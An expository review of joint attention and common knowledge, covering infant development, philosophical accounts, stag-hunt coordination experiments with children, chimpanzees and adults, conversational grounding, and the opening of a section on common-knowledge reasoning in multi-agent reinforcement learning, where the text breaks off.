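# Joint attention and common ground in multi-agent AI: does representing what agents share improve cooperation?

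## What joint attention and common ground are

In joint attention, two or more people attend to the same thing and each is aware that they are doing so together. Common ground is the information that partners assume they share and rely on when they talk or act. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers study both to explain how people cooperate, and computer scientists have built versions of both into robots, dialogue systems and other artificial agents.

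Two strangers, a man and a woman, are waiting on a railway platform when a heron lands between the tracks. If both watch the bird without noticing each other, their attention is only aligned, meaning that it falls on the same thing. If the woman sees the man turn his head, looks where he is looking and finds the heron, she has followed his gaze. Their attention is aligned, but he doesn't know she is there. Joint attention begins when he glances round and meets her eye, and she raises her eyebrows at the bird. Now each is aware that they are watching it together, and either could say "it's after the frogs" without explaining what "it" is.

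Joint attention is triadic, meaning that it involves two agents and an object or event that both attend to. Two people who smile at each other without attending to anything else together have a dyadic exchange.

Researchers do not all use the term this strictly. *Who Leads and Who Follows* (2025) contrasts authors who define joint attention as looking where someone else is looking with authors who require that both people know together that they are attending to the same thing. Many primate species follow gaze, even behind barriers, but *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* reserves "joint attention" for active coordination that both individuals know about. A researcher who counts how often two gazes coincide is measuring aligned attention, even if the study calls it joint attention.

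### How joint attention develops

Infants share feelings with adults before they share attention to objects. From about two months, they hold an adult's gaze and take turns cooing and smiling. Following an adult's gaze to an object comes later. In 1975, Michael Scaife and Jerome Bruner found that most infants aged eight to ten months followed an adult's gaze, and that all those aged eleven to fourteen months did.

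Around their first birthday, infants also point and check the adult's face. An infant who points at a biscuit may want only the biscuit, but some pointing is not a request. Liszkowski and colleagues found in 2004 that infants kept pointing at an interesting event when the adult looked only at the event or only at the infant. They wanted the adult to look at the event and then back at them.

Psychologists disagree about how suddenly joint attention begins. Michael Tomasello, whose theory has shaped much of the field, placed the change at nine to twelve months. *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* argues for a gradual process across the second half of the first year, and *The developmental origins of joint attention in infancy* (2022), a University of St Andrews thesis, found joint attention in some infants by six months. Its later growth is easier to document. For *Developmental Trajectories and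 Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention*, Nilsson Gerholm, Kallioinen and von Rosen (2026) filmed 14 Swedish children playing with a parent between the ages of nine months and three years. They counted an episode only if one partner started it, both stayed focused for at least three seconds, and someone gave an overt sign of sharing, such as a look or a word. Requiring an overt sign was sensible because a parent and child in a small room with a few toys will often look at the same toy by accident. By age three, such episodes filled 76 percent of the time, with large differences between pairs.

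Theory of mind, the modelling of another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions to predict or explain its behaviour, matures much later than joint attention. Harder (2022), in *Joint Attention and Communication*, describes an experiment by Moll and colleagues in which a child looked directly at a blue object while an adult looked at it through a yellow filter, which made it appear green. Three-year-olds said it looked blue to both of them, while children of four to five gave the right answer for each person. Children therefore attend jointly for years before they can compare two views of one object, so joint attention does not require that comparison.

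Tomasello built a theory of human cooperation on these findings. In *Shared Intentionality* (2025), he argues that only humans form joint agencies. Two people in a joint agency each have the goal of acting together, and they know in common ground that they both have it. They fit their roles to each other's, attend jointly to whatever is relevant to the goal, and tell each other things that help. Joint attention and joint activity thus both involve shared engagement, the state of being occupied with the same thing together. Groups also develop conventions, including language, to which everyone conforms, so that strangers within the group can coordinate.

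The claim of human uniqueness is disputed, because other researchers have reported joint attention, joint commitments and conventions in great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans. Tomasello replies that if apes do all this, it is unclear why they have not produced anything like human culture. That is a fair question, but it is not evidence about what apes do when they look at something together. How much sharing attention helps people cooperate is a separate question that has to be settled by experiments.

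### Common knowledge, and why messages fail to create it

The philosopher David Lewis brought common knowledge into the study of coordination in *Convention* (1969). A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the standard formal version. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Then

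Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

where Cφ means that φ is common knowledge and ∧ means "and".

Halpern and Moses analyse a puzzle in which the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because if her forehead were clean, he would see no mud. After the announcement, she knows that he knows. Both answer "no" to the first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered "yes", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" the second time. If the father had instead told each child the same thing privately, neither could have worked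 it out.

Whispering back and forth would not have fixed this, at least if some whispers could go unheard. The coordinated-attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows why. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

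General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, and so will not attack. B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, and A would stay in camp if it had not. A must therefore confirm the confirmation, but then A cannot tell whether that message arrived, and the same problem recurs with every further message.

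Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. With zero messages, general B has not heard of any plan, so the attack fails. Now assume that k messages are too few but that some plan works with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. The plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, so the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that k are too few. Each delivery adds at most one level of "everyone knows that" (E), but a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels.

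People still manage to meet for lunch, partly because they rarely insist on a guarantee. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can attain. People can also establish common knowledge without relying on a messenger, and Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall described two ways of doing so in 1981. One is belonging to the same community. For example, licensed drivers all know what a red light means. The other is being present together when something happens, as when the father speaks to both children at once. The strangers on the platform are present together in this way as soon as their eyes meet.

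### Common ground and grounding

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined the common ground of a conversation as what the participants accept for the purposes of the talk, believe that everyone accepts, believe that everyone believes that everyone accepts, and so on. Acceptance is looser than knowledge, since two people can treat a guess as settled. Clark extended the notion to every activity that people carry out together. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of a piano duet. The players need common ground about content, so that they play the same piece, and about process, so that they come in together. They have to update their common ground about process from moment to moment.

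Grounding means getting something into common ground by presenting, checking and accepting it. An utterance alone does not achieve this. Clark and Brennan analyse a two-phase exchange from a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. She asks, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she answers "no".

- In the presentation phase, Alan puts forward his question for Barbara to consider. He assumes that if she gives strong enough evidence of understanding, he can believe that she has understood.
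- In the acceptance phase, Barbara gives that evidence. Here it takes a detour, because her first response is evidence of trouble.

After a presentation, the listener may be in one of four states. She may have failed to notice that anyone spoke (state 0), noticed it without hearing the words properly (state 1), heard the words without grasping what the speaker meant (state 2), or understood (state 3). Barbara believes she is in state 3 for most of Alan's question but in state 2 for the end of it, so she queries only the end. Her "no" then answers the question and shows that she has understood it. Alan has not succeeded in asking her anything until then.

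Listeners give positive evidence of understanding when they nod or say "uh huh", give a fitting reply, such as an answer to a question, or simply keep paying attention. Clark and Brennan call continued attention the most basic form of this evidence, and speakers watch for it. A speaker whose listener is looking away will often start a sentence, wait for the listener to look back, and start it again. Grounding in conversation therefore relies on something close to joint attention.

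If every sign of understanding needed a sign in return, the partners, like the generals, could never finish confirming that they understood each other. Two features of conversation prevent this. A fitting next turn or an attentive face counts as evidence of understanding without needing a separate acceptance. And people aim only for a mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The partners also try to minimize their combined effort. A speaker who cannot find a good description will offer a poor one with a rising tone and let the listener help, because two short turns take less effort than one perfect sentence.

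### What makes attention joint

If the two strangers on the platform are shy, they could track each other's attention without watching the heron together. He watches the heron, and she notices and keeps an eye on where he is looking. He becomes aware of this and secretly watches her watching him. She becomes aware of that in turn, and they carry on without ever meeting each other's eye. Each tracks the other's attention and the other's awareness of being tracked, but joint attention seems to require something more. Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, and Harder both argue from cases like this, with a dog instead of a heron.

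On the layered account, joint attention consists of states that each person has separately: each sees the bird, each knows that the other sees it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Tomasello has described infant joint attention this way, adding that the infant does not work through the layers explicitly. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke replaced the endless list with a condition that refers to itself. Both people attend to the object, each is aware that both can become further aware of this fact, and each is aware that this whole state of awareness exists.

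Critics object that this asks too much of a one-year-old. Laing cites evidence, which he admits is thin, that children attribute beliefs about beliefs only at around six. Critics also object that the shy strangers have the layers and still lack joint attention. This objection is weakened by the fact that each furtive glance adds only one level, just as each messenger does. The strangers never have all the levels, and a defender of layers can say that this is why they lack joint attention. But the defender still has to explain how two people who catch each other's eye get all the levels at once, and adding more individual beliefs to the list does not explain it.

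John Campbell, another philosopher, reverses the order of explanation. He treats joint attention as a basic relation of experience between two people and an object, one that does not reduce to states that either person could be in alone. Each person experiences the other as a fellow attender and the heron as the thing seen. Joint attention can then give rise to thoughts about what she knows that he knows, though it does not consist of them. This account fits the developmental order well. Its weak point is the case of the shy strangers. Campbell can say that they do not experience each other as fellow attenders, but calling the relation basic does not explain why.

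Naomi Eilan answers that they have not communicated. *Joint Attention and the Second Person* argues that people who attend jointly must each adopt a communicative stance towards the other, a readiness to engage that would make it fitting to say "you". One of its examples is a video of a deaf and blind child playing with her mother. The child feels her mother's arms to check that she is ready, handles a toy, lifts her mother's arm so that her mother can touch it too, and later puts a hand on her mother's chest to feel whether she is speaking. Their gazes never meet, but this is as clear a case of joint attention as the heron example.

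Laing agrees that communication is essential to joint attention but argues that existing versions of the claim fail because of one of two objections. If communicating means intending the other person to recognise one's intention, as in the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of meaning, infants again need sophisticated thoughts about thoughts. If it means feeling connected, as in Eilan's later version, the definition might seem to include two people who secretly admire each other across a cocktail bar and exclude two security guards tracking a shoplifter on a screen, who are surely attending together.

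Laing's own proposal starts from the ability to capture someone's attention by looking at them. When two people make eye contact, they hold each other's attention in a single joint act, like a handshake, which no one can perform alone. While the eye contact lasts, anything either person does is open to both. If one of them then looks towards the heron, the other tends to look too, and when they look at each other again, the bird and their reactions to it become part of a shared perceptual space. Infants are equipped for this early, since babies three days old already prefer faces that seem to look straight at them.

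This is the most usable of the accounts because it names an observable event that separates the shy strangers from the sociable ones. It still relies on a basic relation, since Laing says that eye contact cannot be broken down into two separate one-way looks. The unanalysed element is now the meeting of eyes rather than the triangle. He also considers only vision and leaves cases that depend on touch, such as the child with the toy, to later work.

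Some of the disagreement may come from treating several things as one. *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge* (Siposova and Carpenter, 2019) sets out four levels, each with a matching level of common knowledge.

- In monitoring attention, one person keeps track of what another is attending to.
- In common attention, each is aware that both are attending, but as an observer of the other.
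- In mutual attention, the two are in direct contact with each other while they attend.
- In shared attention, they also communicate about it.

The shy strangers have reached only common attention. Vincini (2023), in *Taking the mystery away from shared intentionality*, accepts many of these distinctions but criticises the explanation that connects them. In Vincini's reading, Siposova and Carpenter explain the jointness of shared attention by a special feel that cannot be described further, and their explanation still depends on three levels of thought about thought.

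The accounts also suggest different designs. A designer who accepted the layered account would give each agent a model of its partner's beliefs, including the partner's model of the agent, and so on as deep as computing power allowed. A designer who followed Campbell would represent the pair as a unit, with a single joint state from which each agent works out its own part. A designer who followed Eilan or Laing would focus on signals that let agents call for, direct and acknowledge each other's attention, and would count an item as shared only after such an exchange. None of these accounts leads to rewarding two agents whenever they look at the same spot, because that requires only aligned attention.

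### How researchers test coordination between agents

An artificial agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The policy is usually a trained network. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Cooperation matters when several agents receive a reward that depends on what all of them do. Many such tasks are coordination problems, in which agents do well only if their choices fit together.

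The stag hunt is a standard small example. Anna and Ben each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell of the table lists Anna's payoff first, then Ben's.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

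Both hunters do best if they hunt the stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets less than one who hunts hare. If Anna thinks that Ben will hunt the stag with probability p, she expects 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so she should hunt the stag only if p is above three quarters. Ben's choice depends in the same way on what he expects Anna to do. Both can end up with hares, even though neither wants to cheat the other, because each doubts that the other will hunt the stag.

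Unlike the generals, Anna and Ben do not need certainty. Suppose only Anna can spot a stag, she rarely does, and they have agreed to hunt one whenever she sends word. If her message arrives nine times in ten, she expects a payoff of 3.6 from hunting the stag, which is more than she would get from the hare. Ben expects 4 once he has the message. The plan works even though the stag's presence never becomes common knowledge between them. A system that gives agents good evidence about each other may therefore help a great deal even if it falls far short of common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Among people, a look can provide such evidence. In *Attending and knowing together*, Siposova found that children playing a stag hunt took a partner's communicative look as a commitment to cooperate.

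Agents can also coordinate without representing anything as shared, by learning a convention, an arbitrary habit that works only with partners that have learned the same one. For example, two agents might earn one point whenever they name the same colour out of ten. After training, both always say green, while a second pair, trained separately, always says violet. Both pairs have a perfect self-play score, which measures how agents do with the partners they were trained with. The cross-play score measures how they do with partners from separate training runs. An agent that says green earns nothing with one that says violet, and over many independently trained pairs, with no colour favoured, agents from different pairs would match about one time in ten.

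Human conventions seldom fail this badly, because a whole community shares them and a newcomer has usually grown up in that community. A convention from a training run is shared only by the two agents that trained together. A high self-play score is therefore poor evidence that agents have understood anything about what they share, so researchers also test zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to coordinate with a new partner without any joint training.

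## Experiments on shared attention in children, apes and adults

A partner's glance might make a child more willing to hunt the stag for two reasons. The child and the partner may now know together that the stag is there, or the child may simply have learned something about the partner, such as that she has noticed the stag or wants to cooperate. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to add shared attention without changing the information each player has about the other. This is hard because most ways of sharing attention also provide such information.

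### Eye contact in a stag hunt

In *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game*, Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2013) built a stag hunt out of three sloping tubes. A four-year-old and an adult sat at the lower end. Plain stickers rolled down the two outer tubes, and each player could catch one by plugging a hole in their own tube with a wooden block. Occasionally a better prize for both of them came down the middle tube, whose wider hole took two blocks to plug. Each player had only one block, so a child who tried for the better prize alone got nothing. A barrier hid where the other player put her block, and a teddy bear "asleep" nearby gave everyone a reason not to talk.

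In the control condition, the adult watched the prizes and never looked at the child. In the other condition, she also caught the child's eye, raised her eyebrows and smiled slightly. On the first test round, 19 of 23 children tried for the big prize when the adult made eye contact, compared with 11 of 23 when she didn't. The gap was smaller on the second round (15 of 19 compared with 13 of 23), but by then the children could have worked out how the adult had played before.

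Children in both conditions could see the adult watching the prizes, so the look added little to what they knew about her attention. They may have inferred a good deal about her intentions from it, because a smile and raised eyebrows at that moment can easily mean "let's get it". Wyman and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the children were responding to joint attention or to an invitation.

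Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter (2018), in *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, kept the eye contact and varied whether it was communicative. In their first study, 72 five-year-olds played a similar game with a puppet, and a small screen left them unsure whether the puppet could see the big prize. The woman working the puppet held her face beside it and either widened her eyes and raised her eyebrows at the child, or let her gaze pass neutrally across the child's eyes and settle slightly to one side. After the communicative look, 28 of 36 children cooperated (78 percent), compared with 17 of 36 (47 percent) after the neutral one. The rate after the neutral look was almost exactly what Wyman and colleagues found with no eye contact, so eye contact alone seems to have added nothing.

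The neutral looks were shorter and drifted away, so the conditions differed in more than communication. Siposova and colleagues also excluded 44 of the 116 children who started, including thirteen who had revealed their choice to the experimenter and ten for whom a look or another step went wrong. More importantly, the children did not know whether their partner had seen the prize, and they would have learned this from a wide-eyed look.

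In the second study, 72 children aged six and seven could choose between a safe "beach" and a "lake" containing treasure, which they could get only if both players jumped in. The treasure was always in plain view. Before choosing, child and adult looked at each other through a tube that showed little more than the eyes, and the adult gave either a communicative or a neutral look. She then stayed on the beach whatever the child did. Of the children who had jumped, 47 percent protested after the communicative look by appealing to what she had communicated ("You should do what you said!"), compared with 17 percent after the neutral look.

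Siposova and colleagues conclude that the children took the look as a commitment. Three quarters of the children in each condition said afterwards that they had expected the adult to jump, which supports this conclusion. The look had not made her jumping seem more likely, but it had given more of the children a reason to complain. This is the best evidence from any of the stag hunts that sharing has an effect beyond that of information about a partner.

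However, the communicative look did not increase cooperation in that study. Because the study was about protest, its final sample contained only children who had jumped, 36 in each condition. Seven others stayed on the beach after the communicative look and eight after the neutral one, so the cooperation rates were about 84 and 82 percent. The treasure was attractive enough to draw most children in anyway, which may have hidden an effect. Still, similar rates are what one would expect if the look had worked in the puppet game mainly by showing that the partner had seen the prize. The tube game of Wyman and colleagues is evidence against that explanation, since the children in it could already see that their partner had seen the prize.

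### Chimpanzees and children when the hunt gets riskier

Chimpanzees can solve a stag hunt without any such look. Bullinger and colleagues gave pairs of chimpanzees a choice between poor food that each could collect alone and better food, the "stag", that took two to reach. Both went for the stag in 91 percent of trials. They hardly communicated, and did so only after one had already gone to the stag and was waiting. Bullinger and colleagues suggested a leader-follower strategy, in which one animal takes the risk and the other sees or hears this and follows. This strategy requires the follower to have information about the leader, but it doesn't require common knowledge.

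Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, tried to make that strategy fail. They made the hare more valuable, so players gave up more by leaving it. They removed or masked the sounds that had alerted players when the stag appeared or a partner left the hare. In half of the trials, a barrier also hid the partners from each other until both had reached the stag. Ten chimpanzees, in 20 pairings, and 24 pairs of four-year-olds played this risky version. Another 20 pairs of children played an easy version modelled on Bullinger's.

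| | Easy game | Risky game |
|---|---|---|
| **Chimpanzees:** both went for the stag | 91% | 53% |
| **Chimpanzees:** communicated before either had decided | 0% | 0% |
| **Children:** both went for the stag | 96% | 85% |
| **Children:** communicated before either had decided | 4% | 48% |

Trials in which one chimpanzee went for the stag and the other stayed behind rose from 6.6 to 31.7 percent, so the chimpanzees did not simply agree to play safe. They also looked back from the hare more often, but no more often when the partner was visible than when the barrier hid it, so they may have been checking on the food.

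The children's own small decline was not statistically significant. Before deciding, they mostly announced facts ("the balls are there!"), and once they had left the hare they switched to orders ("Hurry up!"). Duguid and colleagues interpret the announcements as a way of establishing mutual knowledge of the stag. That may be right, but the announcements also alerted partners who might not have noticed the stag without the sounds. All the children were free to talk, so the study does not show how much talking helped. In at least a third of the risky trials, the children succeeded although neither had spoken before the first of them set off.

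The difference between the species may also have other causes. Children have language, while chimpanzees seem to communicate little in such tasks. *Chimpanzee Coordination and Potential Communication in a Two-touchscreen Turn-taking Game* (Voinov, Call and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence of communication in coordination problems as scarce. The species also differ in motivation. According to *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, chimpanzees will open a door to let in a partner they need, and will pick the more effective of two partners. But when offered the same food for pulling alone or together, they choose each equally often, while children prefer to pull together. Children who like joint work for its own sake will keep attempting it when it becomes risky, regardless of what they know in common.

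Human adults can also fail to coordinate. Brosnan and colleagues had pairs of monkeys, chimpanzees and adult humans play a stag hunt with tokens or symbols, and told them almost nothing about the payoffs. All the species had trouble coordinating on the stag, and the humans did so reliably only when they were allowed to talk.

### Telling adults what their partner knows

Adults can follow a sentence like "he knows that you know", so an experimenter can vary what participants know one level at a time. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker did this in four experiments, published as *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014). Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports 1,033 participants. They played a stag hunt as butchers and bakers in an imaginary market, where they could work together, one making hot dogs and the other buns, or work alone for a smaller,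 certain profit.

With private knowledge, a player learned that working together would pay well that day but not whether the partner knew. With shared knowledge, the player also learned that the partner knew, and in some versions that the partner knew that the player knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to the whole market. Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that roughly 15 percent of people tried to work together when they had private knowledge, 50 percent when they had shared knowledge and 85 percent when they had common knowledge.

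The rise from 15 to 50 percent is easy to explain, since a baker who doubts that the butcher has heard the news has good reason to work alone. The rise from 50 to 85 percent with the loudspeaker is more interesting, because players with shared knowledge already knew that their partner had heard, and one more "she knows that" adds little practical information.

Players may coordinate after a public announcement without reasoning through the levels of belief about each other's beliefs. They may have learned in ordinary life that others act on public announcements, and once enough people do this, others benefit from doing the same. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about one another. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) use this example in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* to concede that the earlier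 experiments, some of them Pinker's own, left open whether a public event makes people reason about each other's beliefs or directly triggers an urge to coordinate.

Related studies make a purely automatic response less likely. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker, 2019) brings together studies in which people use the distinction strategically, in many situations besides markets. Innuendo is the clearest case. When a driver hints at a bribe, the officer may understand the offer but can't be sure the driver knows that, so either can behave as if no offer had been made. People who avoid common knowledge while still getting the message across must be responding to more than whether an announcement is loud.

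In their 2026 paper, De Freitas and colleagues tested what people infer from a public event. In one of two studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two library guards, Sally and Edward, who both see a student spill coffee. In the public version, the guards stand in the open and see each other see it. In another, each peers through a gap in the shelves and catches the other looking, without realising that the other has done the same. In a third, the guards later learn from security footage that they were being watched. Participants rated how confident they were that Edward held beliefs such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the coffee incident", with up to six levels of knowing.

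When the event was public, participants were almost as confident that Edward held the six-level belief as that he knew about the coffee. The researchers then presented a belief with 18 levels, which nobody could hold in mind, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. In the public version, 89.5 percent agreed that he would, compared with 17.5 percent when the guards had seen the spill without seeing each other. An earlier study gave 60 people written stories and found a similar but weaker pattern, with 63.3 percent agreeing in the public case.

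People therefore do draw conclusions about deeply nested beliefs from a public event, apparently by judging that the event is public rather than by reasoning through each level of belief. But participants in these studies did not have to cooperate. Publicness leads people both to attribute common knowledge and to coordinate, but whether the attribution causes the coordination remains untested.

### When shared knowledge passes for common knowledge

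The same participants also overestimated the guards' nested beliefs. When the guards could not see each other, participants rated these beliefs at around 30 to 35 out of 100, while a perfect reasoner would have rated them close to zero. Two of the paper's three authors made the same mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, built a game that makes this mistake expensive. Two colleagues come to work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they have time for coffee in the canteen, and otherwise they should go to their offices. Each has to choose without contacting the other. The players start with ten dollars and lose one cent if they meet in the canteen, two cents if both go to their offices, and as much as $9.21 if they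 split up or go to the canteen too late. (These are the penalties for players who say they are very certain of their choice.)

The reasoning resembles the generals' problem, with bus times in place of messengers. Someone who arrives at 9:00 must go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00, so the office is the prudent choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and makes that choice, so the office is prudent again, and so on back to the earliest bus. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of "both know that there is time", but no arrival is early enough to make it common knowledge. Any rule that sends people to the canteen before a certain time will sooner or later split a pair who arrive on either side of that time, so the only rule that never fails is for both players always to go to the office.

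It is also the better bet under these payoffs. There are 12 equally likely pairs of arrival times, and in two of them one player arrives at 8:50 and the other at 9:00. If both players follow the rule "canteen before nine", they split up one time in six, and each can expect to keep

10 − (1/6 × 9.21) − (5/6 × 0.01) ≈ 8.46 dollars

after one round. If both always go to the office, they keep $9.98.

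Almost nobody played that way. Bolander and colleagues tested 680 people online for up to ten rounds, and 122 Danish computing students for up to 30. Two players who always chose the office would have kept $9.80 each after ten rounds. The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. Players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90 percent of the time, and those who arrived at 8:50 chose it about half the time. When a pair included someone who arrived at 8:50, the two players chose different places almost half the time. Players barely changed their choices after losing money.

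Players who lost did not necessarily reason badly. Suppose you arrive at 8:40 and know how others tend to play. Your colleague arrived either at 8:30, and is almost certainly going to the canteen, or at 8:50, and is equally likely to go to the canteen or the office. You will miss your colleague about one time in four if you go to the canteen and about three times in four if you go to the office. Even a player who understood the whole argument would therefore have done better by going to the canteen.

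The answers people gave afterwards are harder to excuse. The researchers asked what time would be safe to go to the canteen if the two colleagues could agree on one beforehand. About three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that no such time exists. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89 percent said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before nine. Some no doubt used "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. But twelve students who played a version with numbered cards and coloured stones made similar choices, and interviews showed that most also believed in a safe cut-off.

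Bolander and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the market experiments, because Thomas and colleagues told people which kind of knowledge they had, while the canteen players had to work it out. People respond sensibly to the difference between shared and common knowledge once someone points it out, but they are poor at noticing it on their own. They seem to rely on cues that usually accompany common knowledge, such as a loudspeaker, eye contact or an early bus. This works well when the cues are reliable or mistakes do little harm.

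### Seeing where a partner looks and what a partner does

A shared display or workspace constantly gives partners cues about each other, and experimenters can remove some of these cues. In *Coordinating cognition*, Brennan and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people in separate places search the same display for a letter O among many Qs. Some pairs saw a cursor that marked where their partner was looking, some could talk, and some had both. All the pairs did better than people searching alone, but those with only the gaze cursors did best, searching about twice as fast as one person. Adding speech slowed them down because talking took time.

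The gain was clear, but it did not come from joint attention, because the task rewards partners for looking at different parts of the display. A cursor helps by showing which parts the other person is already covering, and up-to-date information about the partner is enough to explain that. Each partner could also see the other's cursor, so both knew the arrangement was mutual, which may have helped them divide the work. Testing this would require a comparison with pairs in which each partner sees the other's gaze but believes their own is hidden.

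*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) studied grounding in a setting closer to ordinary conversation. A director explained to a builder how to assemble ten Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, some could not, and some recorded their instructions on tape in advance. The pairs were much slower when the director could not see the workspace, and builders who worked from the tapes made many more errors. Seeing each other's faces made little difference.

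The videos suggest why seeing the workspace helped directors. Builders held up a block for inspection, or held it over a spot and waited, and directors changed their sentences halfway through in response. A builder who holds up a block is asking "this one?" and knows that the director can see it, so part of the benefit depended on both partners knowing what was visible to both. Part would have come from a one-way view as well, since a director who sees the builder placing a wrong block can correct it whether or not the builder knows that anyone is watching. The timings don't separate these two effects.

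Seeing a partner's gaze can help people cooperate, but it can also be ambiguous. In *Gaze transfer in remote cooperation* (Müller and colleagues, 2013), one person guided another through a puzzle. Pairs did better when they could use the guide's gaze or mouse cursor than with speech alone. But the person moving the pieces hesitated over the gaze cursor, and the pairs needed more words to work out what it meant. People move a mouse to point at things, but their eyes also wander, so a partner has to guess which glances are meant for them. The children who ignored a neutral look but acted on a raised eyebrow were dealing sensibly with the same problem.

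People do not always use each other's gaze. In *Do as eye say* (2013), Macdonald and Tatler had an instructor tell people which building blocks to pick up, with or without looking at the blocks. The instructor's gaze improved accuracy when the instructions were ambiguous. When the instructions were clear, gaze did not affect accuracy, and people did not look at the instructor more often when gaze cues were available.

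### Listeners who start from their own viewpoint

In *Taking perspective in conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) questioned whether listeners consult common ground at all when they first interpret what someone says. They placed a listener and a director on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments had a back, so only the listener could see what was in them. The director might ask for "the small candle" when both could see two candles and only the listener could see a third, smaller one. The director could not have meant the hidden candle, yet listeners often looked at it first, and some reached for it.

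Adult listeners sometimes fail to account for what a speaker cannot see, even when they have hidden the object themselves. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003), Keysar, Lin and Barr had listeners put a roll of sticky tape into a paper bag, out of the director's sight. When the director later asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see, most listeners tried to move the bag at least once during the experiment. On Keysar's account, people first interpret words from their own point of view and only later, if at all, correct for the other person's.

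Critics replied that the test was biased towards the hidden candle, which was the smallest on the shelves and so fitted the words better than the candle the director meant. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, used objects that fitted the words equally well, one of them known only to the listener. Listeners now favoured the shared object as soon as their eye movements could show a preference, but they still sometimes looked at the private one.

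These results conflict less than the debate suggested. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016), in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains*, propose that listeners weigh both viewpoints at once. Listeners can then favor a private object that fits the words very well over a shared object that fits them less well, as in Keysar's experiments, but they favor the shared object when the fit is equal. On this view, common ground affects interpretation from the start but never excludes what only the listener can see.

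Such a listener will make few mistakes in ordinary life, because two people in the same room can mostly see the same things. Mistakes happen when their information differs and neither has noticed. It then helps if the speaker can watch what the listener does. A director who sees the listener's hand moving towards the paper bag can say "no, the cassette" before it gets there.

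## Agents that act on what a group knows in common

The canteen players lost money because they had to judge whether something was common knowledge, and most judged wrongly. Simulated agents can sometimes calculate whether a fact is common knowledge. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) describes MACKRL, a system whose agents make this calculation and then act together without exchanging messages. Here an agent "knows" a fact if the fact follows from what the agent has observed, whether or not the agent is aware of anything.

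### How seeing each other creates common knowledge

Suppose two robots, A and B, stand on a flat field with a ball between them. Each sees everything within a fixed distance, and each knows the other's range. A sees B and the ball, calculates that the ball is within B's range, and so knows that B sees it. B can do the same for A. Each can also work out that the other knows this, that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Because neither can be wrong about what the other sees, the robots gain every level of this knowledge at once, whereas the generals gained only one level per message.

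A third robot, C, stands farther away and has a longer range. It sees A and B, but they do not see it. C can calculate everything that A and B know in common, yet it has no common knowledge with either of them, because neither knows that C is there. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that if every member of a group sees every other member, their common knowledge is everything that all of them see, but if even one member cannot see another, the group as a whole has none. The proof starts with what each agent sees, removes whatever that agent cannot be sure the others see, and repeats. After at most three rounds, there is nothing left to remove, so the infinitely many levels of common knowledge take very little computing.

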